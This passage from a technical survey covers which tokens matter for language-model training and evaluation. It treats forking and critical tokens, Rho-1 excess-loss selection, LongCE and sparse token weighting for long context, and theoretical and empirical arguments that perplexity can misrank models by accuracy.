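Fine-tuning on critical tokens worked best for every model, though only narrowly for Llama. On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8% when fine-tuned on critical tokens, compared with 46.4% when fine-tuned on all tokens.

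These results don't refute those of Wang and colleagues, because they come from a different kind of training. Fine-tuning makes the tokens in a given solution more probable, so training on a fork teaches the model to prefer one of several good routes. Reinforcement learning compares routes by whether they led to right answers. Forks may well be the best tokens for reinforcement learning but a poor choice for fine-tuning.

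### Connectives and numbers

The two approaches still identify different tokens as important. Wang and colleagues found the highest entropy at words like "however" and "since", and low entropy in mathematical expressions. Ruan and colleagues found that numbers made up over 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, over 70% for OLMo2-7B and over 50% for Llama-3.1-8B, while words made up roughly 9%, 15% and 25% respectively.

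Critical tokens also did not have noticeably higher entropy than other tokens. Their mean entropy was 0.20 nats for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.21 for other tokens. It was lower for OLMo2-7B (0.97 against 1.27) and very slightly higher for Llama-3.1-8B (1.71 against 1.67).

The multiplication example shows how this can happen, and the table applies three of the rules to it. The replacement test needs a correct solution, so we assume that the model wrote its first choice, "408", at the end, and that it can still get the right answer from at least one of the other routes.

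| Token | Forking (entropy above 0.672) | Pivotal (changes success by 20 points) | Critical (both replacements fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Since" | yes | no | no |
| "25" | yes | yes | no |
| "425" | no | no | yes |
| "17" | no | no | yes |
| "418", or "408" in the right solution | no | yes | yes |

Entropy depends only on the probabilities p(v), while the replacement test depends on the chances of success S(v) for the model's second and third choices, however improbable they are. "17" is critical because any other number would ruin the answer, even though the model would write another number only once in a thousand attempts. The model could easily write something other than "Since", which makes that token a fork, but the change would make no difference to the answer.

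To solve the problem, the model must choose a route and follow it without error. Several routes usually work, so the model can be uncertain which to take. But once it has written "425 minus", only one number can correctly come next, and a competent model will be nearly certain of it. We should therefore expect many forks to be harmless and many critical tokens to have low entropy.

The methods also exaggerate the contrast. The model's second and third choices in place of a number are usually other numbers, which are wrong, but in place of a word they are often synonyms. The digits of the final answer are also critical almost by definition. Lin and colleagues studied errors that a model had actually made and found a more even mixture. Numbers and mathematical operators made up 45 of their 100 critical tokens on GSM8K and 56 of 100 on MATH, while function words made up 18 and 23, respectively.

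The studies also used different texts. Ruan and colleagues used school problems with solutions that averaged 85 to 240 tokens, which leaves little room to switch approaches. Wang and colleagues used much harder problems and a model that reasons at length, which gave it many chances to write "wait" and try another approach.

Even on school problems, some of the words in the critical set must have been worth learning, not just the numbers. When Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B only on all the numbers in its solutions, it did better than when trained on all tokens but worse than when trained on the critical ones. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse when trained only on numbers than when trained on either of the other two sets.

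### Entropy as an upper limit

He and colleagues give a more exact account of what entropy can show. They ask how much the choice of the next token reveals about whether the final answer will be right. The usual measure is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the outcome after learning which token the model chose. It can't exceed the entropy at that position:

$$I(\text{token};\text{outcome}) \le H$$

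A nearly certain token can't give much information about the outcome, because we could already predict the token. But a high-entropy token doesn't necessarily give much either. In the example, the choice of "Since" has an entropy of 1.33 nats and gives no information about the outcome. The choice of "25" has an entropy of 1.09 nats and gives about 0.06 nats of information. The final number has an entropy of only 0.39 nats but gives 0.33, five times as much as the choice of "25".

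He and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group of tokens at a time, grouping them by whether their entropy was high or low and whether the solution was correct. Training on the low-entropy tokens of correct solutions helped at first, but it took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy on AIME 2024 as training on the high-entropy tokens of those solutions, and the model ended up solving a less varied set of problems. They qualify the use of entropy but don't reject it, since their proposed training method still gives high-entropy tokens more weight.

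Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HTPO*, also combine entropy with other information. They sort tokens into eight groups by entropy, problem difficulty and whether the answer was right, and train the groups under different rules. They report gains over DAPO of 8.6% on AIME 2024 and 6.7% on AIME 2025. In wrong solutions to hard problems, their method penalizes high-entropy tokens more heavily, on the assumption that these are more likely to have caused the error. That would miss a slip like "418". Because the method changes several rules at once, we can't tell from the gains whether the assumption is correct.

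Other papers treat high entropy and importance as nearly the same thing. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) write that critical tokens often have high entropy. They cite Lin and colleagues among others, although that study classified critical tokens by word type and position, not by entropy. Guo, Guo and colleagues improve a model's solutions by having it rewrite parts of them, starting just before high-entropy positions instead of at random ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this was up to 12.6 times as fast as the random version, with accuracy as good or better. Rewriting from a low-entropy position mostly reproduces the same text, so entropy is a sensible guide here even if many high-entropy positions are unimportant.

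### High loss at a fork and at a digit

To compare models by loss, evaluators need a fixed text, usually a reference solution. Suppose the reference solution to the multiplication problem begins with "First", a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.20. The loss on that token is 1.61 nats. It would have been 0.92 nats if the reference had begun with "Since", even though the model would be equally good at multiplication.

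The difference of 0.69 nats comes from wording, but loss would rise by the same amount if the model became half as likely to write the right final number. Average loss does not distinguish between these changes, although only the second makes the model less likely to get the sum right.

Much of the loss at a fork may therefore be irreducible, because the writer of the solution could have gone another way, so a high loss there is not necessarily a fault. It is a fault when, for example, a model gives almost no probability to the only route it could finish. Telling these cases apart requires estimating how likely the model is to succeed on each route, which neither the loss nor the entropy measures.

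A number in the middle of a calculation usually has one right value, so a model that can do the arithmetic can eliminate nearly all of its loss on that number. Suppose a solution contains 50 such numbers, and any wrong one ruins the answer. A model that gives each right number a probability of 0.999 gets all 50 right 95% of the time, while a model that gives each 0.99 does so only 61% of the time, even though their losses differ by just 0.009 nats per number. Real models do better than this calculation suggests because they can sometimes recover from an error, as Lin and colleagues found.

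Keeping only high-loss tokens can discard numbers that later steps of the reasoning need. In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten chains of reasoning by deleting the tokens with the lowest loss under a reference model. With an ordinary reference model, this method tended to delete necessary numbers and symbols, such as the 3 in "1/3".

They therefore trained a reference model on the steps that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had marked as essential. They scored each token by how much its perplexity fell when the reference model was given the problem and its answer, much as LongPPL compares predictions with and without distant text. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 91.6% on the 500 MATH problems after training on chains with 13% of their tokens removed, compared with 90.2% after training on full chains. Removing 42% lowered the score to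 75.6%, so even with the better reference model, many of the discarded tokens had been useful.

Critical tokens also depend on the model. A route that is safe for one model may be risky for another, as with cross-multiplication in Phi-4. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B on critical tokens found with Qwen2.5-7B. This worked better than training on all the tokens of the same solutions, but not as well as training on the critical tokens in each model's own solutions. An evaluator who uses one model to mark the critical tokens in a reference solution therefore can't assume that another model's answers depend on the same tokens.

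## Giving selected tokens more weight in training

The gains from fine-tuning on critical tokens belong to a wider class of evidence. Researchers train two copies of a model on the same text, one with equal weight on every token and one with extra weight on a chosen group, and then test both copies for the skill. If the second copy does better, the chosen tokens probably carried information about the skill that the average had diluted. The weighted loss is

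$$L_w = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where w_i is the weight of token i. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary average loss. A weight of 0 removes a token from the loss, but the model still reads it when predicting later tokens.

As in reinforcement learning, the push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability. Given model B's typical probabilities in the invented example at the start, the skill-dependent tokens supply about 14% of the total push, the easy tokens 40% and the unpredictable ones 46%. Giving the skill-dependent tokens five times the weight would raise their share to about 45%.

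Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) point out in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* that equal weights are preferable with unlimited data, because the loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A gain from unequal weights therefore depends on some limit, such as too little data or training time, or on a test that measures something other than how faithfully the model predicts the training text.

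### Rho-1 and excess loss

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, first tracked how the loss on individual tokens changed during training. They trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a further 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they recorded the model's loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each token's losses.

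| Class | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High to low | Loss fell by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Low to high | Loss rose by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Low throughout | Changed by 0.2 or less and ended at or below the mean | 51% |
| High throughout | Changed by 0.2 or less and ended above the mean | 11% |

The class names fit the rules only loosely. A token whose loss fell from 0.3 to 0.05 counts as "high to low", though its loss was never high. Lin and colleagues think the tokens in the last class are probably unpredictable by nature, but that class would also include a token that depends on a skill the model failed to learn. Many tokens had losses that went up and down without settling, and most of these came from messy text, such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographies.

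Their training method tries to avoid wasting effort on tokens that the model has already learned or can't learn. First, they train a reference model on a small, high-quality collection of text. Next, they compute each token's excess loss, the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model:

$$\text{excess}_i = L_{\text{training}}(x_i) - L_{\text{reference}}(x_i)$$

The reference loss is a rough estimate of the loss that would remain after good training. The method ranks the tokens in each batch by excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus the reference loss, and trains only on the top share. That share was 60% for the smaller model and 70% for a larger one. An earlier method, RHO-LOSS (2022), used the same difference to choose whole training examples.

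In this example with invented numbers, five tokens come from a web forum about geometry.

| Token | Loss, model in training | Loss, reference model | Excess loss | In the top 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | no |
| a username | 9.0 | 9.4 | −0.4 | no |
| "however" | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| "hypotenuse" | 3.2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | yes |
| "25", after "9 + 16 =" | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | yes |

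Ranking by loss alone would have put the username first. "However" is selected only because the method keeps as many as 60% of tokens. If only about 26% of tokens are improving, more than half of those selected must come from the other classes. The method is therefore closer to discarding the least useful 40% of a text than to picking out a few important tokens.

The table compares this method with uniform training on the same web pages. The average covers nine sets of mathematics and science questions, with solved examples in the prompt. The last two columns give GSM8K scores after both versions were fine-tuned on the same 69,000 solutions, which use short programs for the calculations.

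| Base model | Average, uniform | Average, selected | GSM8K, uniform | GSM8K, selected | GSM8K fine-tuned, uniform | GSM8K fine-tuned, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 21.6 | 38.1 | 6.4 | 29.8 | 51.4 | 59.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8 | 66.2 | 42.9 | 66.9 | 77.5 | 81.3 |

Fine-tuning reduced the advantage on GSM8K from 23 points to 8 for TinyLlama and from 24 to 4 for Mistral. Some of the original advantage may have been familiarity with this kind of problem, which both versions then gained from fine-tuning.

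The reference model is a likely source of that familiarity. Lin and colleagues trained it on half a billion tokens of curated mathematics, partly written by GPT models, and the uniform model got no benefit from this data. Using the reference model to choose tokens gives the selectively trained model some information about what good solutions look like. A fairer comparison would add the curated text to the uniform model's training.

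They also tried the method without curated data, training the reference model on the same web pages as TinyLlama. They scored tokens differently here, keeping those on which the reference model had low loss, low entropy or both. The best version raised the average on six mathematics tests from 21.5 to 24.8. The version with curated data had averaged 44.1 on the same tests, so the best version without it achieved about 15% of that gain.

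The smaller gain also has a simple explanation that doesn't involve skill-dependent tokens. Dropping tokens that the reference model finds hard or uncertain removes noise but may also remove some useful tokens. When Lin and colleagues used either score alone to keep only half the tokens, the average was lower than with uniform training.

During selective training, the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly while mathematics scores improved. Lin and colleagues infer that these tokens can hurt performance. But loss can easily rise on tokens a model no longer trains on, so the rise doesn't show that training on them would have been harmful. Lin and colleagues tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they suggest that much larger models may not need selective training.

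### LongCE

Fang and colleagues chose tokens for a narrower skill, the use of distant text. Their training loss, LongCE, weights each token by how much more probable the distant text makes it, with a cap of 5:

$$w_i = \min\left(\frac{p(x_i \mid \text{all earlier text})}{p(x_i \mid \text{last } 4{,}096 \text{ tokens})},\; 5\right)$$

This ratio is the exponential of the long-short difference used in LongPPL. In the invented government report, "of" gets a weight of about 1 and "pilot" gets 4, while "Alvarez", "Tacoma" and "417" all reach the cap. LongCE therefore gives the maximum weight to "417", which LongPPL leaves out. The model being trained computes the token weights itself, so no second model is needed.

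They extended the context windows of several models to 32,000 tokens, using either LongCE or the ordinary loss. EABF and interpolation both adjust rotary position embedding for longer texts. The table gives scores after 200 training steps.

| Model, training text and position method | LongEval, ordinary | LongEval, LongCE | RULER, ordinary | RULER, LongCE | LongBench, ordinary | LongBench, LongCE |
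|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, books, EABF | 24 | 46 | 42.7 | 49.7 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, books, interpolation | 26 | 42 | 35.7 | 36.4 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, scientific papers, EABF | 14 | 16 | 51.9 | 58.6 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, scientific papers, EABF | 14 | 18 | 52.3 | 62.5 | 28.2 | 28.9 |
| Mistral 7B, scientific papers, EABF | 12 | 26 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 28.4 | 31.1 |

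LongCE did better in every comparison, but the gain varied widely with the test and the setting. LongEval accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the first row and by only 2 in the third. All the LongEval scores are even numbers, which suggests the test had 50 questions, so a gain of 2 points would be one more correct answer. On LongBench, the most realistic of the three tests, every gain was below 3 points.

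The improvement did not further reduce performance on short texts. Both models in the first row averaged 36.9 on six ordinary benchmarks, down from 38.6 before the extension.

LongCE has to predict each token a second time from the shorter context, which raised the time for 200 steps from 7 hours to 12.5, an increase of 79%. But 100 steps of LongCE, which would take just over 6 hours, gave 46% on LongEval and 48.3 on RULER, so LongCE was still ahead of ordinary training for equal training time in that setting. A faster version, which moved the short window further each time, took 36% longer than ordinary training. It scored 56% on LongEval, but its LongBench score fell to 25.8, lower than with the ordinary loss.

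Extra weight could also help by making the model learn faster. LongCE divides the weighted loss by the number of tokens, not by the sum of the weights, so the average weight can exceed 1. For example, it would be 1.2 if 5% of tokens had a weight of 5 and the rest had a weight of 1. But Fang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor would mostly cancel out. If the average weight varied between batches, it could still change how much each batch counts.

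In the first setting, LongEval accuracy under the ordinary loss was 24% after both 100 and 200 steps, so faster learning of the same kind would probably not have produced 46%. The RULER results are less clear, because LongCE scored 43.1 after 50 steps, about what the ordinary loss reached after 200, and the ordinary model was still improving.

### Sparse and dense weights

Helm and colleagues kept the average weight at one by making the weights in each sequence sum to the number of tokens. They extended Llama-3 8B's context window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training it on books for 240 steps. Each token's score was the absolute difference between the log probabilities it received from the model being trained, which had the long context, and from a scoring model with a short context. A token scored highly if distant text helped predict it, but also if the short-context model predicted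 it better, which they took as a sign that the long-context model could still learn it.

With sparse weights, the model trained only on the highest-scoring tokens, while dense weights mixed the scores with uniform weights so that every token kept some weight. The scoring model was either the original 8,000-token model, kept frozen, or the model in training with its context cut short. The table also includes MMLU (exam questions with short prompts) and perplexity on held-out books at 32,000 tokens.

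| Weights | Scoring model | Perplexity | MMLU | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none | 8.55 | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
| Sparse, 20% of tokens | model in training | 9.69 | 60.2 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Dense | model in training | 8.87 | 62.9 | 45.1 | 90.1 |
| Sparse, 40% of tokens | frozen original | 8.96 | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Dense | frozen original | 8.70 | 63.1 | 43.9 | 90.3 |

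Uniform weights gave the lowest perplexity and the lowest RULER score. The model that trained on only 20% of tokens had the best long-context scores but the highest perplexity, with an average loss 0.125 nats above the uniform model's. All five models started from the same model and used the same training books, so this is a fairly direct case where ranking models by average loss puts them in the wrong order for long-context skill.

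The gains are small, however, and the largest is limited to one category of tasks. The 20% model's score on LongBench's synthetic tasks rose from 28.3 to 44.8, while its average over the other five categories stayed within 0.1 points of the uniform model's. It also did worse on short prompts. Within the first 8,000 tokens of a sequence, the short and long contexts are the same, so every token there scored zero and the model never trained on those tokens. A frozen scoring model avoids this problem because its predictions still differ from those of the model in training.

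The size of the scoring model hardly affected benchmark results. Helm and colleagues replaced the frozen 8-billion-parameter scoring model with later Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. With dense weights, the trained model got 44.9 on LongBench and 90.5 on RULER when the smallest model scored the tokens, and 44.7 and 90.2 when the newer 8-billion-parameter model did. Compared with uniform training, training took 13% longer with a small scoring model, 24% longer with a frozen model as large as the one being trained, and 27% longer when the model being trained scored its own tokens.

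Results for Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, were weaker. Extending its context from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens with uniform weights gave scores of 34.0 on LongBench and 53.0 on RULER. When the model scored its own tokens, dense weights raised RULER to 54.9 but lowered LongBench to 33.2. Both versions with a frozen scorer did slightly worse than uniform training on RULER. Helm and colleagues suspect that a sixteenfold extension moves the model too far from its frozen scorer for the comparison to be useful.

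The training text also affected the results. With Llama-3 8B trained on long web pages instead of books, uniform weights gave a LongBench score of only 40.0, while the four other weighting schemes gave scores between 41.8 and 43.6. Web pages may contain fewer tokens that depend on distant text, which would leave more room for weighting to help.

### Which of the selected tokens helped

Helm and colleagues tested each direction of the difference separately to find out whether both matter. In each case, they trained Llama-3 8B on 40% of tokens, with the frozen original as the scoring model. In the table, "better" and "worse" mean that the long-context model gave the token a higher or lower probability than the original did with its shorter context.

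| Tokens selected | MMLU | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest differences in either direction | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Better | 59.3 | 43.8 | 85.3 |
| Worse | 64.1 | 40.3 | 77.7 |
| At least twice as probable, plus random tokens | 62.7 | 45.8 | 90.3 |
| At most half as probable, plus random tokens | 63.5 | 44.4 | 89.5 |
| Uniform weights on all tokens | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |

The "worse" row is essentially the rule from Rho-1, with the original model as the reference. It improved MMLU slightly but badly damaged long-context skills. This shows that excess loss is a poor way to choose tokens when the reference model lacks the skill being taught, because it skips tokens that the model in training already predicts better than the reference does. The test isn't a replication of Rho-1, since its reference model had a shorter context and wasn't trained on curated data.

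The rows with random tokens are the most useful to compare. Only about 5% to 15% of tokens had changed in probability by a factor of two in the relevant direction, and random tokens filled the rest of the 40%. Selecting the tokens that had become much more probable gave 1.4 more points on LongBench and 0.8 more on RULER than selecting those that had become much less probable. This supports the idea that a small group of tokens carries some of the long-context skill, but the difference is small and appears to come from single training runs.

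Selecting tokens that gain from distant text was not enough by itself. The "better" row includes nearly all of the tokens that had at least doubled in probability, but fills the rest of its quota with tokens that gained only slightly. It scored 5 points lower on RULER than the version filled with random tokens, and lower than uniform training. Helm and colleagues explain that loss falls naturally as context grows, so slight gains are weak evidence of long-range dependence. Selecting tokens by outcome may also do harm, because a model trained only where its predictions have improved is not corrected where they have got worse.

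### Tokens as targets and as context

All these methods score a token by how well a model predicts it. But each token has two roles in training: the model learns to predict it as a target, and then uses it as context for predicting what follows. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated the two by giving the model different versions of a text for each role:

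$$L = -\sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid c_{<i})$$

y is the text the model learns to predict, and c is the text it reads. In ordinary training, the two are the same. The researchers replaced about 10% of the tokens in y, in c or in both, and measured the damage as the increase in average loss on clean held-out text.

Random replacements came from anywhere in the vocabulary, while predictable ones were words to which a language model gave a high probability after the preceding text. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a random replacement might be "walnut" and a predictable one "Sydney". Under a GPT-2-large trained on clean data, the mean loss in a sample was 17.4 nats for random replacements, 6.6 for predictable ones and 4.0 for the original tokens.

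When the replacements were in both the context and the targets, predictable and random replacements did similar damage. When they were only in the targets, the predictable ones did less damage, as their lower loss would suggest. When they were only in the context, the predictable ones did more. Yuan and colleagues found the same reversal in SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and when they continued training Qwen3 models. With 10% of tokens replaced, predictable replacements were better than random ones by 0.06 to 0.09 nats as targets and worse by 0.04 to 0.07 nats as context.

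A further experiment explains part of the reversal. The researchers varied how well the replacements fitted the text before and after them. When the replacement was a target, a better fit with the preceding text always reduced the damage. When it was context, a better fit with the preceding text reduced the damage slightly if the replacement also fitted the following text, and increased it otherwise. "Sydney" is a plausible answer, so it may lead a model to predict the wrong continuation, whereas "walnut" is less likely to have that effect.

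Masking the loss on unreliable tokens does not always repair the damage they cause. Yuan and colleagues knew exactly which tokens had been replaced with predictable ones, and removed the loss at those positions. This repaired none of the damage, and on GPT-2 it made the damage 13% worse. They then restored the loss and marked each replaced token in the model's input, so that the model could allow for unreliable tokens when making later predictions. This repaired about 40% of the damage in both GPT-2 and SmolLM2.

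Rho-1 masks the loss on the tokens it doesn't select but leaves them in the context, so a plausible error can still mislead the predictions that follow. Masking may still work well on gibberish, because random replacements did more damage as targets than as context. Selecting tokens with low reference loss, as the version without curated data does, would tend to keep plausible errors and discard gibberish.

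The two roles also help explain how a model can learn from 20% of its tokens. Training on the second mention of "Alvarez" can teach the model to store and retrieve the first mention, even if the first has no weight in the loss. An improvement after reweighting shows that predicting the selected tokens was useful, but not that the unselected ones were unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues measured damage only by average loss, so their experiments don't show which skills got worse.

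### Weights for training and weights for measurement

Weights that depend on which token actually came next change the probabilities that a model learns. If token v has a true probability p(v) and a weight w(v), the weighted loss at that position is lowest when the model gives it the probability

$$q(v) = \frac{w(v)\,p(v)}{\sum_u w(u)\,p(u)}$$

Suppose "Alvarez" has a true probability of 0.60, and a model gives it a probability of 0.60 with the distant text and 0.01 without it. LongCE gives "Alvarez" a weight of 5. Adding the distant text lowers the total probability of the other tokens from 0.99 to 0.40, so if they all fall in proportion, each gets a weight of about 0.4. With those weights held fixed, the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives "Alvarez" a probability of 0.95. The model would then rely on the distant text more than it should, and its ordinary loss at that position would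 be 0.55 nats above the minimum.

Real models can't adjust each position separately, so the effect in practice is probably much smaller. But it is one reason a model could get better at retrieval while its perplexity gets worse, as happened with the sparse weights. In a retrieval test, the answer is always in the text, so relying too much on distant text carries little penalty.

Good training weights can also be poor weights for measurement, as the LongCE weights were for comparing the nine finished models. They give ordinary tokens a weight of about 1, which is a drawback when comparing models but helps a model keep its other skills during training.

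## What log loss misses even on the right tokens

Perplexity might disagree with performance because the average includes too many irrelevant tokens, or because the logarithm of a probability is the wrong thing to measure. Fang and colleagues considered both explanations, decided the problem was the average, and developed LongPPL to correct it. In January 2026, Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that both explanations are correct. Log loss depends on how confident a model is as well as on whether its best guess is right, so the less accurate of two models can have the lower loss even when only the tokens that matter are measured.

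### A wrong copy with a low loss

Their first argument is a theorem about copying. A model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to write it out again, always choosing the more probable bit. Let α be an endless string and α_N its first N bits. Suppose the model copies α_N correctly for every N and gives each right bit a probability above 1/2 + ε, where ε is a fixed positive number. Then for any margin ξ, however small, and for every large enough N, there is a string β_N of the same length that the model copies wrongly, although

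$$|L(\beta_N) - L(\alpha_N)| < \xi$$

L is log-perplexity, the paper's term for the average loss over the copied bits. If L approaches zero on α_N as the string gets longer, it also approaches zero on the string that the model gets wrong.

The proof relies on continuity, which Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved for a large class of Transformers in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. Continuity means that for any tolerance η, there is a fraction δ such that if the last token of a prompt stays the same and less than a fraction δ of the tokens change, the next-token probabilities move by at most η. Attention takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens, and in these models one token's weight can exceed another's only by a limited factor. Each token therefore has less influence as the prompt grows.

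To get β_N, flip one bit of α_N. In a long enough string, one bit is less than the fraction δ, so the model's predictions hardly change. It writes out α_N again, with the old bit where the flipped one should be. The loss at that bit is high, but the average divides it by N. The two average losses then differ by at most about

$$2\eta + \frac{C}{N}$$

where C limits the extra loss at the flipped bit and the bit after it. (The next bit needs separate treatment because continuity doesn't cover a change to the last token the model has read.) The bound printed in the paper includes a term that doesn't shrink with N, but applying continuity with a smaller tolerance removes it.

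Suppose a model gives every right bit of a 10,000-bit string a probability of 0.999999. Someone flips bit 5,000, but the model still writes the old bit and gives the flipped one a probability of 0.000001, for a loss of 13.8 nats on that bit. If nothing else changes, the average loss is 0.0014 nats and the perplexity is 1.0014. A second model copies every string correctly but gives each right bit a probability of only 0.99, so its average loss is 0.010 nats, which is higher than that of the model that made the mistake.

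Keeping only the answer tokens wouldn't help, because every bit is part of the answer. Summing the losses would at least show that something had gone wrong with the first model, since its total rises from 0.01 to 13.8 nats when the bit flips. But the second model's total is about 100 nats, so the sum also ranks the two models in the wrong order.

The paper shows that when the loss on α_N approaches zero, the gradient of the average loss on β_N also approaches zero, so training on the miscopied string barely corrects the model. The wrong bit still produces a large gradient, but averaging divides it by the length of the string.

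### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to Transformers whose position information stays within fixed bounds however long the text is. This includes Transformers that use rotary position embedding. It excludes those that use ALiBi, whose distance penalty grows without limit, and those that multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length to keep attention focused in long texts. The proof also requires every earlier token to get some attention weight, so it doesn't cover layers that attend only to the latest few hundred tokens.

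It doesn't give a length at which the failure begins, because δ depends on the model and could be tiny. A real model with a limited context window might never reach that length. A model of fixed size with an ordinary output layer also can't reach zero loss on α_N, because its probabilities are always below 1, but they can be so close to 1 that this matters little in practice.

Pasten and colleagues looked for signs of continuity at ordinary lengths. They gave several models a row of 190 zeros to continue, then flipped some of the zeros to ones at random, 100 times for each number of flips. With one flip, none of the models ever changed its next token. With nine, only two models ever did. Flips near the end of the row had the most effect. Replacing standard attention with length-scaled attention made the models much more sensitive, as the theory predicts. But continuing with a zero is a sensible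 response to 189 zeros and a single one, so the test shows stable predictions but no mistakes.

The second test used pairs of prompts with different right answers. Each model was given 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with a one-token error, and was asked whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 21% of pairs, and Phi-4 never did. Larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 detected more errors than smaller ones. Even the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini failed at least 20% of the time. These failures are consistent with continuity, but a model that is bad at finding syntax errors would also produce them. The improvement with size suggests that skill explains some of the difference.

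### Accuracy and confidence

The second argument concerns the logarithm itself. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ. When it is right, its loss is −ln(1 − γ), and when it is wrong, its loss is −ln γ. The average loss is

$$L = -a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

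The table applies the formula to three invented models. The fourth column shows how often each model would be right if it sampled from its probabilities instead of always choosing the more probable answer. The last column shows the average loss each model would have if its confidence equalled its accuracy.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Average loss | Right when sampling | Loss if confidence matched accuracy |
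|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 68% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 58% | 0.33 |
| 85% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 84% | 0.42 |

The least accurate model, at 80%, has the lowest average loss. The 85% model is also right more often when answers are sampled, but its loss on each wrong answer is 3.9 nats, compared with 1.6 for the 80% model. The 90% model always assigns probability 0.60 to its chosen answer and 0.40 to the other, so its loss is still substantial when it is right.

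Setting two average losses equal gives the accuracy a′ that a model needs in order to tie with another after its γ changes to γ′:

$$a' = \frac{L + \ln\gamma'}{\ln\gamma' - \ln(1-\gamma')}$$

With a confidence of 0.98, a model needs an accuracy of 87.7% to match the loss of the 80% model, which is more than the 85% model has. Plotting a′ against the change in confidence gives what the paper calls iso-perplexity curves. All combinations of accuracy and confidence along a given curve have the same perplexity.

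One set of curves starts from a model that is right half the time. If its confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, its accuracy has to rise from 50% to 65% to keep the loss from increasing. Many of the confidence increases on these curves require accuracy to rise by more than 5 or 10 percentage points. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100%, because a mistake made with complete certainty has an infinite loss.

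Another set starts from a confidence of 0.6 and varies the accuracy. Here a model that is already accurate can lower its loss by becoming more confident, even if it also becomes less accurate. For example, if the table's 90%-accurate model rose to a confidence of 0.8 and fell to 77% accuracy, its loss would still drop slightly.

This second case complicates the paper's conclusion that perplexity tends to favour less confident models. Log loss penalizes both underconfidence and overconfidence, but not equally. If a model is right 80% of the time, cutting its confidence from 0.8 to 0.5 adds only 0.19 nats to its average loss, while raising it towards 1 can increase the loss without limit.

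The penalty is useful when someone needs to know how far to trust each prediction, because log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true ones. It becomes a problem when an evaluator uses log loss to find out which model gives more right answers.

### Parity on longer strings

To see how often this happens in a trained model, Veličković and colleagues used parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The rule is simple, but changing any bit reverses the answer, and Transformers trained on short strings have trouble with longer ones.

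They trained a Transformer for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits, saved it every 100 steps, and tested the saved versions on new strings. The score was micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every prediction is one of two labels. On strings of familiar lengths, the correlation between average loss and score was −0.94, so loss was a good guide to the score. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, meaning that versions with lower loss tended to score worse. The most accurate version on the long strings had one of the highest losses. It also had one of the lowest mean entropies, meaning that its predictions were among the most confident.

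Unequal confidence is a plausible explanation. On a task with two possible answers, a model that is right 55% of the time with a confidence of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.09 nats, while one that always gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. When a model has barely learned a task, the safest way to get a low loss is to give the answers equal probability.

The experiment is small, though. All the versions come from one training run, so they are not independent. If most of the scores on long strings were close to 50%, some of the differences between them could be noise. The researchers wanted to estimate how often the worse of two versions would have the lower loss. The correlation doesn't measure this directly, but counting the pairs that loss puts in the wrong order would. The result is best read as an example of loss failing as a guide on unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't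 show how common such failures are in large language models.

### Miscalibration among selected tokens

A model is miscalibrated when its probabilities don't match how often it is right. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a standard way to separate this from the rest of the loss:

$$L = \text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}$$

Calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible adjustment of the model's probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the rest, and it measures how well the predictions distinguish one answer from another. The last column in the table of three models shows the refinement error. The 85% model's loss of 0.60 nats consists of 0.42 of refinement error and 0.18 of calibration error. The 80% model has a lower loss only because it has no calibration error.

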